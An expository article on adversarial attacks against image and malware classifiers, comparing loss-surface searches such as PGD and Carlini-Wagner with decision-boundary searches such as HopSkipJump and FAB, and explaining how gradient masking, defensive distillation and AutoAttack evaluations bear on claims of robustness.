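# Defences against both loss-surface and decision-boundary adversarial attacks

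## Two ways of searching for the same adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The standard examples are images. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes a network that recognises a tiger cat in a photograph but labels it a bus after a slight change to the pixel values. People often cannot tell the two pictures apart. Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the effect in 2013, and researchers have since published many attacks (procedures that find such inputs) and defences (changes to a model or its training that are meant to stop attacks).

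*Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (Fidel, Bitton et al., 2020) describes attackers as searching for adversarial examples and sorts their search methods into two families. A loss-surface attack changes the input to raise the model's loss, usually by following the gradient. A decision-boundary attack moves along the border between two classes until it reaches the point nearest the original input. A defence can obstruct one search and leave the other as easy as before, so anyone who builds or evaluates a defence has to understand both.

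### What both searches look for

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel intensities, scaled to between 0 and 1), computes one score per class, and outputs the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns these raw scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, a single score $s$ is enough, and the sigmoid $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns it into the probability of one of the classes.

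Calling a change small requires a norm, a rule for measuring its size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists the three widely used norms. The $L_0$ norm counts the altered pixels, the $L_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of them matches human perception exactly. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in $L_\infty$ for most of its tests of models for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. That budget lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

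The loss measures how poorly the model's output matches the true label. It is usually cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the true class $y$. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. The loss surface is the loss as a function of the input, with the weights fixed. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores tie.

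Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, write down the quantity that connects the two pictures. For an input $x$ of true class $c$ with class scores $f_l$, the boundary distance is

$$d(x)=\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad\text{such that}\quad \max_{l\neq c} f_l(x+\delta)\ \ge\ f_c(x+\delta),$$

with $x+\delta$ still a legal input. A tie counts as a misclassification. It follows that **an input is robust at $\varepsilon$ exactly when its boundary distance exceeds $\varepsilon$**. The argument takes two lines. If some misclassified point lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, then the nearest misclassified point is at least that close, and $d(x)\le\varepsilon$. If $d(x)\le\varepsilon$, then the nearest misclassified point lies inside the budget and is itself an adversarial example.

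Both families of attack search the same set of misclassified points. Loss-surface attacks increase the loss within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the input to test whether the ball contains any of these points. Decision-boundary attacks follow the boundary to measure how far the input is from the nearest one.

Neither search is guaranteed to find the exact boundary distance $d(x)$. Computing it is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, and the exact methods that exist do not scale to large networks. A successful attack gives an upper bound, so if it finds a misclassified point at distance 1.3, the boundary distance is at most 1.3. An attack that finds no misclassified point does not prove that none exists. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack, is likewise an upper bound on the true value.

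A classifier with two inputs makes all of this concrete. Let the score be

$$s(x)=3x_1+4x_2-2,$$

with class A where the score is positive and class B elsewhere. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be any real numbers, and take the point $(1,1)$, whose true class is A. Its score is 5. The gradient of the score is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so a walk straight downhill loses 5 points of score per unit of distance. The boundary distance in $L_2$ is therefore $5/5=1$, and the walk meets the boundary at $(0.4,\,0.2)$. In $L_\infty$ the answer is different. Lowering both coordinates by the same amount loses $3+4=7$ points per unit, which puts the boundary at $5/7\approx0.71$. A boundary distance means nothing until somebody names the norm.

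### Climbing the loss surface

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's problem as a maximisation,

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathcal S$ for the set of allowed changes. The cheapest attempt at it is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step $x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

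$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).$$

Read from the inside out, one iteration goes like this. Backpropagation, the same machinery that trains the network, gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attack moves the input by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the step has left the allowed set, the projection $\Pi$ puts the point back at the nearest allowed position, which for $L_\infty$ only means clipping each coordinate. The sign belongs to $L_\infty$; for an $L_2$ budget the attack uses the gradient divided by its length. (The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

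On the small classifier, with cross-entropy on the sigmoid of the score and an $L_2$ step of 0.25, PGD starts at $(1,1)$ and moves in the direction $-(0.6,\,0.8)$. Four steps bring it to the boundary at $(0.4,\,0.2)$ and a fifth crosses it. If the budget is 1.1, the projection pulls the fifth point back to distance 1.1, where the score is $-0.5$ and the label is B, so the attack succeeds. If the budget is 0.9, PGD stops at the edge of the ball at $(0.46,\,0.28)$, where the score is still $+0.5$. It fails because there is no adversarial example within that budget. Each run tests only one budget, so an evaluator has to run PGD again to test another.

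Real loss surfaces have many peaks, and a single climb may end on a low one. The standard remedy is to start from several random points in the ball. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each test image they examined, using images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits). The climbs ended at clearly different places but at very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack using only the loss gradient would find much better maxima than PGD does. The evidence is good for the networks they tried, but it concerns only attackers who rely on gradients, and they acknowledge that it does not rule out isolated higher peaks.

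The two-class example hides a small difference between raising cross-entropy and changing the label. With three classes, suppose one candidate input gets probabilities of 0.40 for the true class and 0.30 for each of the others. Its cross-entropy is 0.92, and the model labels it correctly. Another candidate gets 0.45 for the true class and 0.55 for a rival, so its cross-entropy is only 0.80, but the model mislabels it. An attack that keeps only the input with the highest cross-entropy would keep the first candidate and discard the second, which is the adversarial example. Partly for this reason, Croce and Hein (2020) prefer losses based on the gap between the true class's logit and the highest rival logit, because the sign of that gap determines whether the label is correct.

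Carlini and Wagner had already built their attack on such a gap. Theirs is a targeted attack, meaning that the attacker picks the wrong class $t$ in advance, whereas an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. It looks for the smallest change that works and takes no budget. The condition "the model answers $t$" is too jagged for gradient methods, so they replace it with a function that falls to zero or below when the condition holds:

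$$f(x')=\max\big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\big).$$

Here $Z$ are the logits, and $\kappa$, normally 0, sets how confidently wrong the model must be. The attack then minimises distance and penalty together,

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x'),\qquad x'=\tfrac12(\tanh w+1).$$

The $\tanh$ substitution keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 for any value of $w$, so the optimiser can search all values of $w$ without clipping.

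The attack depends on a suitable choice of the constant $c$. If $c$ is too small, the distance term dominates and the input never reaches the boundary. If it is too large, the first steps reach a misclassification by a needlessly long route. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest $c$ that succeeds. In their comparison of designs, they tried 20 values of $c$ per image, with 10,000 optimiser steps for each. They also restart from random points near the original and keep the closest result. For the small classifier, the effect of $c$ can be calculated exactly. At distance $r$ along the downhill line, the objective is $r^2+5c(1-r)$, which is smallest at $r=2.5c$, so the attack first touches the boundary at $c=0.4$ and returns the distance 1.

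Before settling on this $f$, they compared seven candidates. The best and the worst differed by a factor of three in the quality of the adversarial examples, and the worst was cross-entropy, the most common choice in earlier work. They attribute its poor performance to how much its gradient changes during the search. The gradient of the cross-entropy term averaged about $2^{-20}$ near a clean image and about $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, so a constant large enough to start the search is around a million times too large by the end.

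Fidel and colleagues put the Carlini-Wagner attack in the loss-surface family because it runs gradient descent on a differentiable objective. But it returns an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary.

### Walking the boundary with labels alone

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues reverses the procedure by starting with an input that the model already misclassifies, however far it is from the original, and moving it closer. An untargeted attack can start from random noise, redrawing every pixel until the model's label differs from the original's. A targeted attack can start from any image of the target class.

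Each iteration starts with a random sideways step, which stays on the sphere around the original image and so leaves the distance to it unchanged. The attack then takes a short step inwards, towards the original. If the model still misclassifies the result, the attack keeps it; otherwise it discards it and tries again. The attack tunes the sizes of both steps using the model's labels. Where the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of the sideways steps should land on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the step is too long for the local curvature, and the attack shortens it. The inward step shrinks as the walk nears its closest point to the original, and the attack has converged when that step is practically zero.

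This procedure uses neither the loss nor the scores, but it needs many queries. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, Brendel and colleagues counted about 1.2 million forward passes per image for the Boundary Attack run to convergence. Carlini-Wagner took 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool, a fast gradient method described below, took about 7 forward and 37 backward. The Boundary Attack finds adversarial examples of about the same quality. In untargeted tests, its median perturbation was smaller than Carlini-Wagner's on CIFAR-10 and on three networks for ImageNet (large photographs in 1,000 classes), but larger on MNIST. In targeted tests, the setting for which Carlini and Wagner designed their attack, Carlini-Wagner's median perturbation was smaller on all three datasets.

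Much of the walk's expense comes from rejected proposals, each of which costs a query. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, put those discarded labels to use. Write $\varphi(x')=+1$ if the model misclassifies $x'$ and $-1$ if it does not. HopSkipJump starts from a misclassified point and repeats a short cycle:

1. Binary search. Query the midpoint between the misclassified point and the original, keep the half whose ends have different outcomes, and continue until the remaining gap is tiny. Stop just on the misclassified side, at a point $x_t$.
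2. Estimate the normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary. Draw $B$ random unit directions $u_b$, move a very small distance $\delta$ from $x_t$ along each, and query the label. Then average:

$$\hat v=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\varphi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b.$$

3. Step from $x_t$ along $\hat v$, deeper into the misclassified region. Try a length equal to the current distance from the original divided by $\sqrt t$, and halve it until the model misclassifies the new point.
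4. Go back to the binary search with that point.

The average in the second step works because directions that cross into the misclassified region get a plus sign and the others get a minus sign. Their sideways components cancel, and the remainder points across the boundary. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a point on the boundary, the expected direction approaches the true normal as $\delta$ shrinks. In practice, the binary search stops slightly to one side, so one label outnumbers the other. Chen and colleagues subtract the mean label to reduce the noise this causes. The number of directions starts at 100 and grows with $\sqrt t$.

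Step 3 moves away from the boundary point that the search has just located, but the next binary search then runs along a new line towards the original and meets the boundary closer to the original. The cycle settles where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point always has this property (in the small example, the line from $(1,1)$ to $(0.4,0.2)$ runs exactly along the gradient), but other points can have it too. Chen and colleagues therefore prove convergence to a stationary point, which may not be the nearest boundary point.

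HopSkipJump needs far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack. In untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with 1,000 queries per image, it reached a median $L_2$ distance of 0.56, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. With 20,000 queries, the distances were 0.13 and 0.27. ImageNet is harder, and HopSkipJump had not converged there after 25,000 queries.

### The same boundary behind a flat loss

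Multiplying the small classifier's score by 1,000 before the sigmoid gives the model $\sigma(1000\,s(x))$. Every label stays the same because the score keeps its sign. The boundary does not move either, so $(1,1)$ is still at distance 1 from it.

The loss surface does change. For true class A the cross-entropy gradient at an input with final score $z$ is

$$\nabla_x L=-(1-\sigma(z))\,\nabla_x z.$$

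Before the multiplication, $z=5$ and the first factor is 0.0067, which is small but leaves a usable direction. Afterwards, $z=5000$ and the factor is about $e^{-5000}$, or $10^{-2171}$, far below the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, which is about $10^{-45}$. The computer rounds the gradient to exactly $(0,0)$, so every PGD step has length zero. PGD stays at $(1,1)$, with the correct label, whether the budget is 1.1, 2 or 50. An evaluator who ran only PGD would report that this input is robust at every budget.

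A random start helps only if it happens to land where the gradient is nonzero or across the boundary. In 32-bit floating point, $e^{-z}$ becomes zero once $z$ passes roughly 104, so the gradient is nonzero only within about 0.02 of the boundary. With a budget of 1.1, about 2 in 100 random starts meet either condition, so in two dimensions an evaluator would succeed by trying enough of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and for a flat boundary at the same relative distance, the share of successful starts is practically zero.

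A binary search on labels runs the same way on both versions of the model. It starts from $(0,0)$, which both label B. The midpoint $(0.5,\,0.5)$ gets label A, and the next midpoint, $(0.25,\,0.25)$, gets B. The search converges to $(0.286,\,0.286)$, at distance 1.010 from the original. One HopSkipJump cycle from there, assuming a perfect estimate of the normal, reduces the distance to 1.0025.

| | Score $s$ | Score $1000\,s$ |
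|---|---|---|
| True boundary distance | 1 | 1 |
| Loss gradient at (1,1), 32-bit | (−0.020, −0.027) | (0, 0) |
| PGD from (1,1), budget 1.1 | finds an adversarial example | finds nothing |
| Binary search from (0,0) | distance 1.010 | distance 1.010 |
| After one HopSkipJump cycle | distance 1.0025 | distance 1.0025 |

Researchers call this state gradient masking, in which nearby adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer lead to them. Carlini and Wagner found it in networks trained with defensive distillation, which had raised the average size of the logits from 5.8 to 482. In the 2020 paper, Croce and Hein instead shrank the logits of a published CIFAR-10 model by dividing them by a constant, which does not change the model's decisions. PGD was ineffective on the original model, whose gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, but became far more effective after the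 division.

The problem comes from taking the gradient through the sigmoid, not from using gradients as such. The Carlini-Wagner attack works on the score before the sigmoid, where the scaled model still has a usable gradient of $(3000,\,4000)$. Scaling lowers the smallest successful $c$ from 0.4 to 0.0004, which a binary search over $c$ will find if it reaches low enough. However, the attack's objective still depends on the scale, and Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

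### How an attack searches and what the attacker can use

The path a search follows is separate from the information it uses, so the difference between loss-surface and boundary attacks in the example is not a difference between using gradients and using only labels. Much of the literature blurs this distinction because the best-known boundary attacks happen to need only labels.

Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. White-box access gives the attacker the whole model, including its weights and gradients. Score-based access gives only the output scores for inputs the attacker chooses, and decision-based access gives only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a substitute model, without querying the target during the search, and then tries them on the target. Chen and colleagues count this as a decision-based attack, but Brendel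 and colleagues put it in a separate category because it usually requires knowledge of the training data.

DeepFool is a boundary attack with white-box access. It treats the network as if it were linear around the current point, computes where the nearest class boundary would then be, steps there and repeats until the label changes. For a linear approximation the distance has a closed form, which Croce and Hein give in the FAB paper for the boundary between the true class $c$ and a rival $l$:

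$$\frac{|f_l(x)-f_c(x)|}{\|\nabla f_l(x)-\nabla f_c(x)\|_q},\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

This is the "score over gradient length" from the small example, with the length measured in the norm that matches the budget. An $L_2$ budget uses $q=2$, which gave the 5 above, and an $L_\infty$ budget uses $q=1$, which gave the 7. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio is still $5000/5000=1$.

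DeepFool moves towards the boundary nearest its current point without accounting for the original input, so it tends to travel further than necessary. Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) addresses this by projecting both the current point and the original onto the estimated boundary and moving to a weighted average of the two projections. The closer the current point is to the boundary, the more weight its projection gets. A slight overshoot helps the search cross the boundary. Once the model misclassifies the point, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back towards the original and restarts from there, so that the search follows the boundary towards the original. Finally, FAB refines the result with a few interpolation steps between the best point and the original, which take little compute.

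Croce and Hein prove that rescaling all the logits or shifting them by a constant does not change FAB's output. A single run also gives a distance for every test input, from which an evaluator can compute robust accuracy at every perturbation budget. However, FAB still needs a usable gradient of the logits. Carlini and Wagner saw DeepFool, which also follows the decision boundary, fail on distilled networks when it took its gradients after the softmax, because those gradients are almost always zero and so rarely gave it a usable direction.

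*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), by contrast, uses no gradients and does not follow the decision boundary. It searches at random within a fixed perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. The $L_\infty$ version first covers the image with vertical stripes, each shifted by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. It then picks a square patch at a random position, resets the colour shift in that patch to $\pm\varepsilon$, and queries the scores. It keeps the change only if the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes has narrowed. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule, and the search stops at the first misclassification.

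Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish Square Attack from label-only methods, although people sometimes group them together because neither needs a gradient. The scaled classifier shows why the distinction matters. If the attacker sees the logit, a change that lowers it from 5000 to 4800 is a measurable improvement. If the attacker sees only the sigmoid's output, both values round to 1.0 in 32 bits, so the attacker can't tell which changes help and has to try patches at random until one flips the label. This would soon work with two coordinates, but it is much less likely to work on an image.

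| Attack | What guides the search | Access | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | gradient of the loss | white-box | success or failure at one ε |
| Carlini-Wagner | gradient of a logit gap plus distance | white-box | smallest change found |
| DeepFool | linear estimate of the boundary | white-box | a nearby boundary crossing |
| FAB | the same, with a pull towards the original | white-box | smallest change found |
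| Square Attack | random patches that narrow the score gap | score-based | success or failure at one ε |
| Boundary Attack | random steps that keep the label wrong | decision-based | smallest change found |
| HopSkipJump | boundary normal estimated from labels | decision-based | smallest change found |

The remaining combination, a loss-surface search with decision-based access, also exists. Chen and colleagues compare HopSkipJump with one such attack, Limited Attack by Ilyas and colleagues, in which the attacker receives only labels, builds substitute scores from them, and runs projected gradient descent (PGD) on those scores. Withholding scores from users therefore does not by itself restrict an attacker to boundary searches, and an attack that follows the boundary may depend on gradients as heavily as PGD does.

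## Why defences against the two searches grew apart

Fidel and colleagues assume, based on several theoretical papers, that every classifier has adversarial examples close to inputs it classifies correctly. A defender can still make these examples harder to find, or push them so far from the original inputs that the altered picture no longer resembles the original. Fidel and colleagues say that most earlier defences, if not all, did only one of these, and that they know of none that dealt with both loss-surface and boundary searches.

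The defences they list as hiding adversarial examples include k-winners-take-all, a network layer that passes on only its largest activations. Those they list as pushing adversarial examples away include two versions of Jacobian regularisation, which penalises large derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its input. Their own defence adds one penalty to hide adversarial examples and another to push them away.

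Pushing adversarial examples out of the budget is a stronger defence than hiding them. Multiplying the small classifier's score by 1,000 hid its adversarial examples from PGD but left the boundary at distance 1, where HopSkipJump could still find it. Hiding therefore works only against attackers who search in the way the defender expected. Moving the boundary past $\varepsilon$ leaves no adversarial examples within the budget for any search to find. Some defenders have hidden adversarial examples by accident while trying to push them away.

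### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues tried to increase the distance from inputs to the decision boundary. They defined a network's robustness as the smallest change to an input that alters its label, averaged over inputs. They reasoned that if the output changes slowly around an input, an attacker needs a larger change to flip the label, so training should shrink the gradients.

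Their method, defensive distillation, uses a softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides every logit by $T$ before the exponentials:

1. Train a network in the usual way, but at a high temperature such as $T=100$.
2. Run it on the training images and record its class probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
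4. Deploy the second network with $T=1$.

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with an attack that computes the derivatives of the network's outputs, picks the most useful pixels, changes them by a large amount and stops after altering 112 features. At $T=100$ the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The defence changed accuracy on clean images by at most 1.37 percentage points. The average size of the gradients was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues took these tiny gradients as a sign that the model had become smoother.

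They also reported that the smallest successful change on MNIST had grown from 1.55% of the pixels to 13.79% at $T=20$. However, they measured this by counting the pixels their own attack altered. An attack that searches poorly also alters more pixels, so the higher count could mean either that the boundary was farther away or that the attack was worse at finding it.

The mistake lies in the temperature. With $F_i$ for the probability of class $i$ and $z_i$ for its logit, their derivative simplifies to

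$$\nabla_x F_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{l\neq i}F_iF_l\,\nabla_x(z_i-z_l).$$

A higher temperature would shrink this if the logits stayed fixed, but training changes them. To produce confident answers through a softmax that divides by 100, the network learns logits about 100 times larger, and they keep that size when $T$ goes back to 1. One probability then rounds to 1 and the rest to 0, so every product $F_iF_l$ of two different classes vanishes. Papernot and colleagues said their account of this last step was an intuition that needed formal analysis.

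Training the small classifier from the previous section at $T=100$ would produce the score $100\,s(x)$. As with multiplying by 1,000, the loss gradient at $(1,1)$ rounds to zero and the boundary stays at distance 1.

Gradient attacks themselves exposed the problem within a year. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax, made two smaller changes to Papernot's attack, and got the distilled network to assign their chosen wrong class to 96.4% of MNIST images. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network. This comparison is weaker evidence against distillation than it seems because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, they had tuned the attack on distilled networks. In a longer paper, they introduced their own attack, which succeeded on 100% of images in all three norms. They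 also made high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and found that these fooled the distilled one without using its gradients.

Some attacks did not even need the repair. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler methods get past distillation, including TGSM, the targeted version of the fast gradient sign method. This can happen in the small classifier, where a targeted attack lowers the loss for the wrong class, $-\log(1-\sigma(100\,s))$, whose gradient at $(1,1)$ is about $(300,\,400)$. Saturation wipes out the gradient for the true class but leaves this one at full size, provided the software computes the loss from the logits and does not first round the wrong class's probability to zero. So distillation blocked loss-surface search only when the attack differentiated particular functions, such as the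 loss for the true class.

Brendel and colleagues then ran the Boundary Attack on distilled networks, giving it only the predicted label. They report the median, over 1,000 images, of the squared $L_2$ distance divided by the number of input dimensions.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2 × 10⁻² | fails | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | fails |
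| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Brendel and colleagues call the perturbation sizes fairly similar. The square roots of these sizes are ordinary distances, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The distance rises from 1.68 to 1.81 on MNIST, or 8%, and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10, or 52%, which is more than "fairly similar" suggests. Still, a distance of 0.20 spread over 3,072 colour values typically changes each value by less than one level on the 0 to 255 scale. Nobody would see that change, and FGSM had found no adversarial examples.

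### Why defenders kept testing with gradients

Papernot and colleagues described existing attacks as "approximately optimal regardless of the targeted model" and did not expect distillation to start an arms race, though they conceded that other methods might still work. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) then reported that distillation also weakens the fast gradient sign method. But that is another gradient attack, so testing it couldn't reveal a problem that all such attacks might share. Carlini and Wagner instead concluded from this episode that stopping a sub-optimal attack implies little about other attacks, so a defender who sees an attack fail should find out why.

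Differences in computation also helped drive the defences apart. Running the Boundary Attack to convergence on 1,000 images would take about 1.2 billion passes through a single model. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that PGD had become the most popular test because it needs little computation and performs well in many cases, and that most papers relied solely on PGD or weaker versions of it.

The first defenders also had no good label-only attack to test against. When Brendel and colleagues surveyed the field in 2017, they found none that worked on deep networks and scaled to natural images. Older methods handled only linear classifiers and a few similarly simple ones. A line search in a random direction worked on any classifier, but the changes it produced were orders of magnitude larger than those of other attacks. Another method trained a substitute model on labels obtained from the target,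 which had worked on MNIST but was unproven on CIFAR or ImageNet. DeepFool moved towards the decision boundary, but it needed gradients. Distillation's designers therefore could not reasonably have tested their defence against a good label-only attack, but anyone publishing after HopSkipJump appeared in 2019 had less reason to omit that test.

The two lines of research also assumed different attackers. Carlini and Wagner assumed complete access to the network, and defended this as conservative and realistic because an attacker without access can train a substitute. Brendel and colleagues considered deployed systems, such as autonomous cars and speech assistants, where outsiders see only the final decision. They attacked two commercial image-recognition models from Clarifai, one for brand names and one for celebrities, using only the name each model returned. These models were harder to attack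 than the standard ImageNet networks. Most of the changes to the images were far larger, and some left slightly noticeable noise.

Brendel and colleagues also listed a simple defence for each kind of access. Masking the gradients stops gradient attacks, randomness such as dropout obstructs attacks that use scores, and training on adversarial examples from several other models resists transfer attacks. Defences can easily develop separately when people choose them from such a list, because someone worried about stolen weights works on gradients while someone running an online service works on what each query reveals.

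This division is flawed because white-box access includes decision-based access. An attacker who holds the weights can run the model on their own machine and query it for labels without limits or monitoring. A claim of white-box robustness therefore covers decision-boundary attacks too, whether or not the evaluator ran one.

### What AutoAttack combined

In March 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings. AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

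The first attack is Auto-PGD (APGD) on cross-entropy, with 100 iterations. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and a poor choice can make a weak model appear strong. APGD starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22% of the iterations. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last check. After halving, it restarts from the best point found so far.

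The second attack runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1 with the first class correct, the value is $-2/4=-0.5$. Multiplying all three by 1,000 gives $-2000/4000$, which is still $-0.5$. The inflated logits that distillation produces therefore have no effect on this loss. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

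The other two attacks are FAB, again aimed at nine wrong classes, and one run of Square Attack with 5,000 queries. FAB adds a search for the nearest boundary point, and Square Attack adds a search that needs no gradient. None of the attacks in the package works from labels alone.

Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers. Five of their CIFAR-10 results show what the mixture adds. The first is for the model of Mądry and colleagues, which was adversarially trained on examples that PGD generated during training. The others are for defences by Wang and Zhang (2019), Pang and colleagues (2020), Chan and colleagues (2020), and Xiao and colleagues (2020), whose defence is k-winners-take-all. The budget is 8/255 in $L_\infty$, except for k-winners-take-all, where it is a nearly equal 0.031. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

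| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
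| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

A cross-entropy search barely lowers the accuracy of Pang's model, yet the model has no robustness. Using only FAB, the boundary attack, would have given Chan's model a robust accuracy of 58%, when the true figure is below 1%. FAB also failed to break any image on k-winners-take-all, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to about 20%. Hiding the gradient there hindered the boundary search more than the loss-surface search, so a boundary attack that depends on gradients does not solve the problem of gradient masking.

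### Was the gap in the defences or in the testing?

Taken literally, the claim by Fidel and colleagues is wrong. Mądry's model kept 44.75% of its images against a loss-surface search and exactly the same share against a boundary search. Adversarial training had already moved the boundary, and both searches measured much the same result. Fidel and colleagues do not discuss adversarial training. They also place randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, among the defences against loss-surface attacks, whereas Croce and Hein count it as a provable defence. (Provable defences were not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.)

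The claim holds for defences that worked by spoiling the gradient, and there were many. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of 13 of the 49 models by more than 10 percentage points, and of 8 by more than 30. A large drop is only a rough sign that a defence was hiding adversarial examples, but it suggests that about a quarter of these models had this or a similar serious problem.

Weak testing was far more widespread. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in 48 of 49 cases, usually by a few points. The lack of a boundary search also explains fewer of these overestimates than Fidel and colleagues imply. In Croce and Hein's main results, eleven models lost more than 10 points. APGD with cross-entropy found a lower accuracy than originally reported on five of them, FAB on nine, and APGD with the DLR loss on all eleven. A loss-surface attack with a better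 loss would have exposed all eleven overestimates, though it would still have overstated the robust accuracy of k-winners-take-all by about 14 points.

Fidel and colleagues cite a study by Tramèr and colleagues (2020) that supports the same conclusion. Tramèr's team designed attacks against 13 published defences and used black-box boundary attacks in two cases, where gradient attacks did poorly or needed too much computation. Two cases in 13 are enough to justify running a boundary attack on every new defence, but too few to show that the field is neatly divided into two camps. Most of the gap was in testing. The defences that really did stop only one kind of attack passed peer review because they were tested against only that kind.

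Neither set of figures shows how many more defences a label-only attack would have broken, because AutoAttack does not include one and the models for some defences were not supplied.

### Two recent defences

Researchers still sometimes test defences against only one family of attacks. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, defend a malware classifier by rounding its input features more coarsely when the model is unsure. They assume an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the defence, but test only with gradient-based attacks: FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, Auto-PGD and a version of PGD constrained to the format of program files. They justify this by calling gradient attacks "the most common and effective approaches in practice", which is close to what Papernot and colleagues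 believed ten years earlier.

To guard against gradient masking, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi pass gradients through the rounding step with a standard approximation and include attacks adapted to the defence. But they attribute their strong result against Carlini-Wagner to the rounding, which they think disrupts the gradient, and still treat the similar results across attacks as a sign of genuine robustness. Five attacks that rely on the gradient would also give similar results if the defence had disrupted it. A label-only attack on the same feature vectors would help show whether the defence is robust or only masks the gradient.

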